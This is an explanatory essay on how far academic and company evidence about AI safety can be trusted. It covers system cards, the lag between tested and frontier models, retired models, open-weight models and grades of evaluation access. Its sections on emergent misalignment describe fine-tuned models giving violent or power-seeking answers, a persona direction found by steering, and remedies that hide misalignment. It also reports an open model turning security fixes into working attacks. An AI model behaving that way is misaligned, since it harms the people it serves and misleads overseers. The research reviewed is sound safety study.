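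The academic route fails readers in other ways. Experts can take months or years to review a major mathematical result, and even a much shorter review can outlast an AI model. Because negative results are hard to publish, a useless safety technique can also look effective. Suppose 20 groups test one, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. The chance that at least one group gets a false positive is

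1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If only that group publishes, readers will think the technique works. Reporting the model's failures, as Sutherland requested, would help with the same problem in mathematics, though mathematicians seldom publish their own failed attempts either.

### What a reader of a system card can check

| Claim in the card | What a reader can check | What the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
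| A score on a public test | Whether the released model gets a similar score, if the card gives the settings | That the model hadn't trained on the questions, and that the company didn't pick its best run |
| A score on a private test | Whether the description makes sense | The questions, the grading and the score |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | How it responds to similar requests, within the terms of use | How often it refuses across all users |
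| An outside evaluator tested the model | The evaluator's own report, if there is one | That the company gave the evaluator enough time and access |
| The risk is below the company's limit | Whether the published results support that conclusion | That the company left out no result that would change it |

Readers also have to trust that the company tested the version it released. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning puzzles, found that OpenAI's final o3 model did worse on them than a preview version had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. The foundation found this because it had its own test and could run both versions. Only the company could make that comparison with a private safety test.

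Company ties can be equally hard to see. OpenAI set a record on FrontierMath, a test made up of difficult mathematics problems, before the public learned that the company had funded it. Readers would have wanted to know about the funding when deciding how far to trust the score, even though it doesn't make the score wrong.

Anyone can check the reasoning in the last row of the table, even without access to the model. One independent analyst examined OpenAI's published tests of whether o1-preview, a 2024 model, could help people make biological weapons. According to Transformer, he accepted that OpenAI had reported its multiple-choice scores, but he couldn't tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and he doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

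## How far behind current models is academic evidence?

Even a university paper that discloses everything a system card leaves out may describe a model that most people have stopped using. Two large studies from 2026 examine this lag. One compares the models that academics test with the best models available at the time, and the other measures the age of the models in medical papers. Both mostly cover papers on how well models do practical work, such as diagnosing patients or writing code, so they are only indirect evidence about safety research.

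### The distance from the best model

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) started with 112,303 OpenAlex records from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched search terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". The researchers used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They also labelled a sample by hand to check the screening.

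They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models mean anything. For each paper,

gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which the team could calculate it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The score of the best available model rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months of progress behind.

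The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. Academics were moving to better models, but about two-thirds as fast as the best models improved. The gap varied widely across papers and fields. About 17% of papers tested the best model available, and the median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning but 12.63 in education.

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts:

- **Temporal lag:** newer and better models have come out since the release of the one tested. A team that tested GPT-4 in late 2025, after the release of GPT-5 that August, would have this problem.
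- **Tier lag:** the developer released a stronger model from the same family within 90 days of the tested one, and it was available when the test took place. An example is testing GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available.
- **Unreported settings:** the paper doesn't say how the team ran the model, such as whether it could use tools or had its reasoning mode on.

The median tier lag depends heavily on one release date. It was 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers whose model had a stronger sibling, and it had to be positive because the team counted only siblings with higher scores. For nearly two-thirds of these papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the team's data are exactly 90 days apart, the maximum allowed. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier. Using that date would exclude the pair and reduce the median to 8.54 points.

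There is stronger evidence that papers leave out model settings. Among papers on models that can reason at length, only 2.2% of abstracts said whether reasoning was on. Abstracts have little room for such details, but the figure was still only 21.2% in the full texts the team could read. Just 36 of 3,052 full papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much settings can matter with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and take away nine advantages one by one, ending at about 10%. The example shows how small losses can multiply, since nine steps that each keep 90% of a model's performance leave only 39%. It isn't a measurement of the effect of settings, because they had direct measurements for only three steps, and each of those also switches to an older model.

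Many readers will see only the abstract. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (margin of error about five points) stated conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% a year. A doctor might therefore read that language models fail at diagnosis when the researchers tested only GPT-4o mini, without reasoning or web search.

### Guessing when a test took place

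Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The assumed date affects the size of the gap because it determines which rival models count. For example, a paper published in October 2025 has to be compared with GPT-5 if its tests took place that month, but the gap is smaller if they took place in April, before GPT-5 was released.

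The right-hand column of the table converts each gap into time at 12.5 points a year.

| Assumed test date | Median gap (ECI points) | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 14.84 | 14 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 10 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 | 4 |
| Date given in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 | 3 |

The gap among the 746 papers with known test dates is about a third of the main estimate. Most academics may run their tests well over 180 days before publication, which would make the main estimate too high. Authors who record their test dates may also be more careful to choose a recent model. In addition, the full texts the team could obtain came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, before the gap had grown so large.

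The 10.45 figure is therefore far too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The conclusion that academics test models well behind the best is better supported, because the median gap was positive under every assumption about dates and on two other scales of capability. The gap also grew in every case, though by as little as 1.83 ECI points a year in one case. The first row of the table is useful on its own because it is close to the gap a reader faces when a paper comes out.

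Vague model names add more uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor classified 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 as testing GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 174 named such a model. Most of the others referred only to "ChatGPT", which the team treated as GPT-3.5 even though the product had run on newer models for some time. When the team instead took "ChatGPT" to mean the model the product ran on at the time, the overall median gap fell to 9.01.

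### Medical papers and the age of their models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, used a simpler measure, the evaluation lag. This is the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. They searched for model names in the titles and abstracts of 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, dated January 2023 to June 2026, and could calculate the lag for 5,775 of them.

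The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (18 months) in spring 2026. Some increase was inevitable, since ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023. A model family that gets no new versions also ages by one quarter every quarter, so the lag would grow even if researchers' habits stayed the same.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened if researchers had kept choosing model families in the same proportions as in 2023. For each quarter, they calculated the average lag of papers on each family, then combined these averages using the 2023 proportions instead of the actual ones. On this basis, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by spring 2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter. The share of the expected ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer families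 was therefore

1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753 ≈ 56%,

with a 95% range of 50% to 65%. A figure of 100% would mean that the lag had stayed constant, and 0% would mean that researchers had stuck to their 2023 choices.

The measure can understate the lag because it counts a paper that names GPT-4 as using the newest version of GPT-4 available at publication, even if the researchers used the original. If every study had used the earliest version of the family it names, the lag would have grown about twice as fast. But the team's list of releases ends in 2025, so it omits models such as GPT-5.5, which reached OpenAI's API in April 2026. This makes some of the most recent papers look more out of date than they are.

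### Do randomised trials lag because they are slow?

Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a model or not, usually give the strongest evidence about a medical tool, but they tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag mainly because of the models they test, rather than because trials take a long time. Of the 58 trials whose model they could date, 36 (62%) named a family that had received no new version since the end of 2023. They call these families discontinued, though some were still available to use. Among preprints, 15.6% named a discontinued family. The 22 trials on families still receiving updates had almost the same lag as other kinds of study. If this explanation is right, researchers could remove much of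 the lag by choosing different models, without running trials faster.

This finding is weaker than it looks, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues labelled model families as discontinued in hindsight. A team that started a trial of GPT-3.5 in early 2023 was testing a current model, which became outdated during the trial. This was more likely in slower trials, so slowness itself could explain why so many trials tested families that were later discontinued.

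The comparison among updated families doesn't rule this out either. Suppose one team tested the original GPT-4 in a two-year trial and another spent a month testing GPT-4.1. If both published in the same quarter and named GPT-4 as the family, their measured lag would be the same, because the measure counts both studies as tests of the family's newest version. It therefore misses most of the delay that a long trial causes.

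Some of the 62% may also come from vague model names. The study counts "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, and its search pattern seems to do the same with "ChatGPT-4", so some of these trials may have used a newer model than GPT-3.5. The figures show that most published trials name old model families, but not how much of this is due to researchers' choices.

Neither study shows how far behind safety research is. A safety preprint may be closer to the three-month lag than to the 21-month one. In medicine, though, rigorous safety research is rare. Only about 0.7% of the records on safeguards came from trials or other prospective studies, compared with 2.5% of all records.

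### One study from test to citation

This example is invented, but the model dates are real. A university team tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and publishes its paper about 180 days later. A year after that, a government adviser cites the paper in a report.

| Date | The study | The models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) |
| November 2024 | The team runs its tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is five months old |
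| May 2025 | A journal publishes the paper | OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 come out in the same quarter |
| August 2025 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5 (ECI 150) |
| October 2025 | | Anthropic retires Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| May 2026 | The adviser cites the paper | GPT-5.5 has been on OpenAI's API since April |

When the paper is cited, the model is 23 months old and has been unavailable for more than six months. The team ran its tests five months after the model's release. Writing, review and publication took only six months, and another 12 passed before the citation. Even if publication had been instant, the adviser would be relying on a 17-month-old model.

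Many real papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were out of date even sooner. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 172 biomedical papers that used the model, including 57 that came out after Anthropic had retired it.

### Results that nobody can repeat

Once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it. Other researchers can still check the original team's calculations if the team published the model's answers, but they can't try different questions or find out whether a surprising answer was a fluke. *Language Models as a Service* (2023) reports that OpenAI removed a version of GPT-3.5 from its list of available models in May 2023, which made experiments on it impossible to reproduce.

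Wolfrath and colleagues measured how often biomedical papers use models that companies have retired or will soon retire. They used a version of GPT-4o to find model names in the abstracts of papers from 2022 to early 2026, then compared publication dates with the dates on which companies had retired the models or planned to. They counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, counting a paper that used three models as three mentions. For 42% of these mentions, the company had retired the model before publication or was due to do so within two years.

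Most of that 42% involves models that became unavailable after publication, or were due to become so. Only 2.9% of mentions involved a model that was already unavailable when the paper came out. One company's decision can affect a large part of the literature. When the team checked in July 2026, OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October, and these two models accounted for about four in ten mentions.

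Companies may also update a model without changing its name, or change the hidden instructions it receives, and some products have no public version numbers. A researcher who repeats a test on "ChatGPT" and gets a different answer can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or OpenAI changed the model.

Sometimes a company withdraws only the feature a study needs. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) notes that OpenAI had stopped supporting the interface the study used, which made the study's results hard to reproduce. OpenAI had also removed access to some of the probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigned to each possible next token. Researchers use these probabilities to see how close a model came to giving a different answer, which they can't learn from the text alone.

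Open-weight models avoid these problems if researchers keep a copy of the weights, but many researchers rent access to the models instead. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Anyone with suitable hardware could still run the withdrawn models from their weights, but the largest of the eight has 675 billion parameters, far too many for most academics' machines.

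### What an old result can still show

A finding about an old model can still be true of new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor say they measured how far the models studied in papers were behind the best models, and didn't test whether any paper's conclusion was wrong. To check a conclusion, someone would have to repeat the paper's test on a newer model, with good settings, and compare the results.

Their data count indirectly against the idea that most negative findings come from bad choices of model. If old models were making academics too pessimistic about AI, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models that were further behind. But after adjusting for field and year, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, a difference well within the margin of error. This isn't conclusive, because the papers tested different tasks and a weak model may be good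 enough for an easy one.

How long a finding stays accurate probably depends on the kind of claim. Findings that models cannot do something will usually become outdated first. A 2026 model may well solve a kind of problem that a 2024 paper found a model could not solve. A finding that a model could do something lasts longer, since newer models can usually do it too.

Evidence that an older model was dangerous is more informative about current models than evidence that it was safe. If a careful study found that GPT-4 gave no useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, readers could infer little about the risk from a current model, because more capable models may give better help. If the study found that GPT-4 did help, there would be good reason to suspect newer models as well, unless their developers had added safeguards.

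Findings that a safeguard works or fails are harder to apply to newer models, because a developer can block a particular trick within days and a new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. A paper's list of successful prompts may stop working within a month, though its explanation of why a type of safeguard fails may remain useful for years.

Research methods stay useful the longest as models change. The calculation showing that a company gains from publishing only the best of many private scores does not depend on any particular model. The finding about malicious documents in training data is more likely to last than most because it held for models of several sizes. Researchers can't tell from one model whether a result will change as models grow.

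Findings about people go only partly out of date when companies release new models. People will still tend to accept confident advice, but the consequences may change, since trusting a chatbot too much does less harm if the chatbot is usually right. Studies of how users react to a chatbot's mistakes may therefore remain accurate while their estimates of the total harm become outdated.

### Reporting, repeating and replacing

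The easiest remedy is for authors to report exactly what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI and want journals to reject papers without review if they lack any of three items: the exact model version, a claim that matches the kind of model tested, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. The test date isn't one of the three, even though missing dates caused the largest uncertainty in their own study. A separate version of the checklist requires the date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two versions.

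Guidelines for medical trials already ask for the model version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials gave a version or similar detail, but they searched only titles and abstracts, so some of the others may have given it in the full text. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers from top journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version. Only 50.9% gave the date of the tests, and 15.1% dealt with random variation in the model's answers. Authors seem to report the model's name far more reliably than the other details needed to repeat the test.

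Repeated runs would help with that random variation. Sarkar asked models to read a set of instructions and list the rules and conditions in it, then made the same request up to five times. He compared each pair of lists, A and B, with the Jaccard score:

J = number of items in both lists ÷ number of items in either list.

Two lists of ten items with eight in common score 0.67 (8 shared items ÷ 12 distinct items). The average score ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent. Sarkar then repeatedly drew new samples of the instructions to see whether the ranking would change. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of samples, but the top model stayed first in only 68%. A study that ran each test once on one small sample could easily have ranked the wrong model first.

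Repeated runs also make it easier to compare old and new models. If a model's score varies by five points between identical tests, a three-point improvement in its successor may be due to chance. Sarkar recommends publishing every raw answer and the date of measurement, so that other researchers can still study the variation after the model is no longer available.

Even a well-reported study can't be repeated once its model has been retired. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others will need to repeat for many years, and storing the weights alongside the paper. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) offers a checklist for deciding when a closed model is good enough. Researchers can use an open model to support a claim about how language models learn, for example, but they need to test a particular closed product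 to support a claim about its safety.

For long trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest allowing the model to be replaced partway through. A hospital trial might compare doctors who have an AI assistant with doctors who don't, and update the assistant whenever a better model comes out. The trial would measure the effect of having an up-to-date assistant rather than one old model.

Switching models during a trial makes the results for each model less precise. If a trial divides its patients equally among four successive models, the margin of error for each model is about twice as large as if all the patients had used the same one. A new model could also introduce a new danger, so the researchers would need to test it before the switch and record which version each patient's doctor used. They should also set the rules for switching before the trial begins, so that they can't keep changing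 models until they get a result they like.

None of these measures ensures that academics will test the best models. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to those models, because teams without that money may keep testing older or free versions. They did not measure how much of the gap comes from cost. They plan to repeat their audit in 2028.

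## What can academics learn from open models?

Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model can continue studying it after the developer retires it, and they can examine the whole model without asking permission. This is the best argument against the claim that academics are shut out of research on advanced AI, but its strength depends on how closely open models resemble the closed ones that most people use.

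### What researchers can do with the weights

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. API users don't see them. Researchers who hold the weights can record the activations while the model answers and look for patterns, such as a direction that is strong when the model gives false answers. They can also change the activations. If h is the list of numbers at one layer and v is a direction, they replace h with

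h′ = h + αv

and watch how the answers change as α grows. This technique, called steering, lets them test whether a pattern causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it.

Researchers can also retrain the model on any data they like, save a copy at every stage and rerun the same test years later. They control how the model runs, too. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's open model and ran it on its own servers. CAISI warned that hosted versions might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. To check its set-up, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

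Open models are also cheaper to test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack. It came to about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running 3,000 attempts, enough to support a claim that a failure is rarer than one in a thousand, would cost about $255,000 with Claude and $3,600 with DeepSeek.

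Academics were relying on companies' open models well before ChatGPT. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

But open weights usually come without the training data, earlier versions of the model or any record of how people used it. Closed products also include filters and monitoring around the model, which researchers can't study by downloading an open model.

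### Four months behind, or six

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and generously counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

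Both governments' tests of GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, gave similar answers.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It may not keep narrowing. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its own cyber index at 6 to 7 months.

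The four-month figure is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on the public SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 75%, but by 36 points on CAISI's private programming test, where it scored 42%. The private test may just be harder, which would also widen the gap. The four-month figure also leaves out closed models that companies have finished but not released, because Epoch AI can't count them.

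Even so, an eight-point gap is smaller than the 10.45 points that Gringras and Salahshoor estimated for the median academic paper. Their figure is uncertain and covers a longer period, but it suggests that many academics could get closer to the frontier by switching to the best open model. They might have to rent hardware, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200s and newer chips, which few university groups own.

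### Similar ability, different behaviour

An open model can be four months behind closed models in capability and still behave differently from the closed models of four months earlier. GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability, but CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits.

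Developers shape a model's safety behaviour mostly in post-training, where each company decides for itself what the model should refuse. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports large differences in safety between two versions of a Qwen model, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't, although both started from the same pre-trained model. *aiXamine* (2026) likewise concludes that post-training affects safety more than size does, though very small models may be unable to learn complex safety behaviour.

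*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models for alignment on a five-point scale. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open models 3.41, and the nine lowest-scoring models were all open. But OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B came seventh, ahead of several closed models. It was much less capable than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, with an ECI score about nine points lower.

A refusal rate measured on GLM-5.2 is almost useless for estimating Claude's. Findings about how training changes a model might carry over better, and researchers have tested one such finding on both open and closed models.

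### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, a team outside OpenAI, reported that training a model to do one narrow bad thing could make it behave badly in general. Without access to GPT-4o's weights, they used OpenAI's API to fine-tune it on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They also trained a version on secure code for comparison, and ran the experiment on several other models.

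The version trained on insecure code sometimes gave violent or power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, although none of the training examples expressed such views. The team called this behavior emergent misalignment. The version trained on secure code didn't give such answers, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misaligned answer rate of 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was, because choosing questions after seeing the answers almost guarantees a higher rate.

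Other researchers then reproduced the effect on open models small enough for a university group. Edward Turner and colleagues went down to half a billion parameters, and some of their 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent. They used harmful medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, an addition of rank r has

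r × (5,000 + 5,000) parameters,

or 10,000 at rank 1, compared with 25 million in the full matrix. A rank-1 addition to a single matrix was enough to produce the effect.

The models were small enough for Anna Soligo and colleagues to look for the cause of the misalignment. They found a direction in the models' activations by subtracting the average during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones. Adding this direction to a normal model's activations produced misaligned answers, and removing it from misaligned models made their answers more aligned.

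### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI published its own investigation in June 2025. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations. This is a second network that describes each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 2.1 million of them. The team then:

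1. measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers;
2. steered the model with each of the 1,000 most promising;
3. kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly;
4. read the texts that activated those ten most.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters in pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened these personas because they made those answers more likely, and the model then showed the personas' other behaviour too.

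Much of this work required things that only OpenAI had. Outsiders couldn't read GPT-4o's activations, train the autoencoder on part of its pre-training data, or get a version of the model that had never had safety training. That version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one after the same fine-tuning, so safety training probably neither causes the effect nor protects against it. Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers and read its private reasoning, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

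Some of the results were directly useful for safety. The strongest feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps removed nearly all the misalignment.

OpenAI's staff had everything they needed to make the original discovery, but outsiders with API access published it first. OpenAI then used 44 of Betley's questions in its tests and interpreted the features partly with *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of chat logs that university researchers had collected. The outsiders also depended on OpenAI, which had chosen to sell fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

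Academics have since used open models to repeat much of OpenAI's analysis. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn found similar features in four open models. Steering with individual features raised the misalignment rate of normal models to as much as 62%. The paper was published in August 2026, 14 months after OpenAI's. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) went further by using a model's activations before any harmful training to partly predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers.

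### Does the finding transfer?

The two most direct comparisons both found emergent misalignment in open and closed models, but they differ on how common it is. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained two OpenAI models and two open Qwen models on Betley's data. They asked each model the eight selected questions 30 times and had GPT-4o rate the answers' alignment from 0 to 100.

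| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Drop due to insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 (open) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (open) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

The last column is the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code. All four models got much worse, but GPT-4.1's drop was more than twice Qwen3's. Secure code also lowered the Qwen scores, but not the GPT scores. The training method may explain part of this, because Costa and Vicente used LoRA for Qwen, while they say OpenAI's service changed all the weights.

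Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models on 240 unfinished sentences. In one, someone betrays the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship after it was trained on secure code, and go after the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. GPT-4o again showed this effect of insecure code, but only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Both have over 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models didn't show it, so models from the same company can differ.

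An academic who had trained only an eight-billion-parameter model on insecure code would probably have concluded that emergent misalignment didn't exist. Turner found it in much smaller models, but used different training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became misaligned. This result is less surprising because bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to their test questions about harm.

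The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model became broadly misaligned after low-rank LoRA training, but the effect almost disappeared as the rank rose to 64. Smaller Qwen2.5 models barely showed the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32 throughout, so they may have missed cases that would have appeared at a lower rank.

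Schreiber and Goldstein got an idea for reducing misalignment by studying open models. They saved each model every few training steps and found that it had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early usually avoided the problem. They couldn't try this on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service didn't provide the intermediate versions, so they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance.

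That 76.5% may be too optimistic. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that some common remedies hide the problem in GPT-4o without removing it, and that misaligned answers return when a prompt looks like a coding task. A remedy that works on ordinary questions therefore needs testing in other settings too.

The evidence supports using open models to find out that a problem is possible and how it might arise, but estimating how often it happens in a closed model still requires testing that model. Explanations are the hardest findings to transfer from open models to closed ones. Costa and Vicente found that internal representations of different characters in Qwen3, an open model, became less distinct after insecure training. They couldn't look inside the closed models, so they had to infer the same change from questionnaire answers.

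Open models are also good for testing research methods. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used four of them to simulate auditors with different levels of access. The experiment did not need approval from any closed developer.

### Who decides which models are open?

Academics don't need permission to study an open model, but a company has to release it first. Besiroglu and colleagues list commercial reasons for releasing one. Outsiders find faults and make improvements for free, new employees already know the company's tools, and an open model can help sell a related product. Companies can also steer research this way, since academics study the models they have access to. These reasons weaken once a model becomes valuable enough to keep from competitors.

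One company's decision about whether to publish a model's weights can greatly change the gap between open and closed models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 on the ECI and Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models of spring 2026, scores 151.6. Meta's Muse Spark scores 155.1, but Meta offered it only through an API. If Meta had published the weights, the gap would have been about four points instead of eight. Alibaba, whose Qwen models appear in most of the experiments above, also offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

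Safety concerns could lead developers to stop releasing weights. AISI notes that developers of open models can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw a dangerous model, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Open models are ideal for repeating experiments because they remain available, but this also means that a release can't be reversed. If developers stopped releasing weights, academics would keep the models they already had, but these would fall further behind newer models every month.

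Fully open projects release more than a model's weights. The best known is OLMo, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the training data, the code and intermediate versions of each model. Researchers can search the data for test questions, or find out when in training a behaviour first appeared. Open training data would also strengthen work like that of Vetter and colleagues, who searched a million documents from an open collection for text that activated their misalignment features and found stories about villains and domination. Such a search can show what kind of text activates a feature, but if the developer keeps its training data secret, researchers can't confirm that the model learned the feature from those documents. With OLMo, they could check whether the documents were in the training data, then retrain a small version without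 them to see whether the feature still forms.

OLMo isn't tied to a company's product plans, but someone still has to pay for its training. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters. That should be enough to study emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, since this appears in smaller models. But it is far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found misalignment from training on insecure code.

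## How much access does a safety evaluation need?

The developer of a closed model, unlike that of an open-weight one, decides what a tester sees. Companies worry that giving access will expose trade secrets or let someone steal the weights, while testers worry that with too little access they will miss a danger and lend their name to a claim that the model is safe. How much access a tester needs depends mostly on the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

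### Four grades of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms from software testing and adds a fourth, outside-the-box access. Each question in the table needs more access than the one above it.

| Grade | What the tester gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Does the model help with a cyberattack when asked in these 500 ways? |
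| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as token probabilities | How close did the model come to a dangerous answer it didn't give? |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to change them | Does a pattern that appears when the model lies also cause the lying? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, documents and staff | Did the training data include the test questions? |

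Outside-the-box access, such as access to a company's documents, is separate from the other kinds and doesn't have to come last. A company can give a tester its documents or its model weights without giving both.

Token probabilities are useful because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its k tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Suppose "Yes" would be a dangerous answer to some question, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000. A grey-box tester can read that probability after one run. A black-box tester would have to ask the question about 100,000 times to expect to see "Yes" once. Reading probabilities is less useful for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous instructions in countless ways and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

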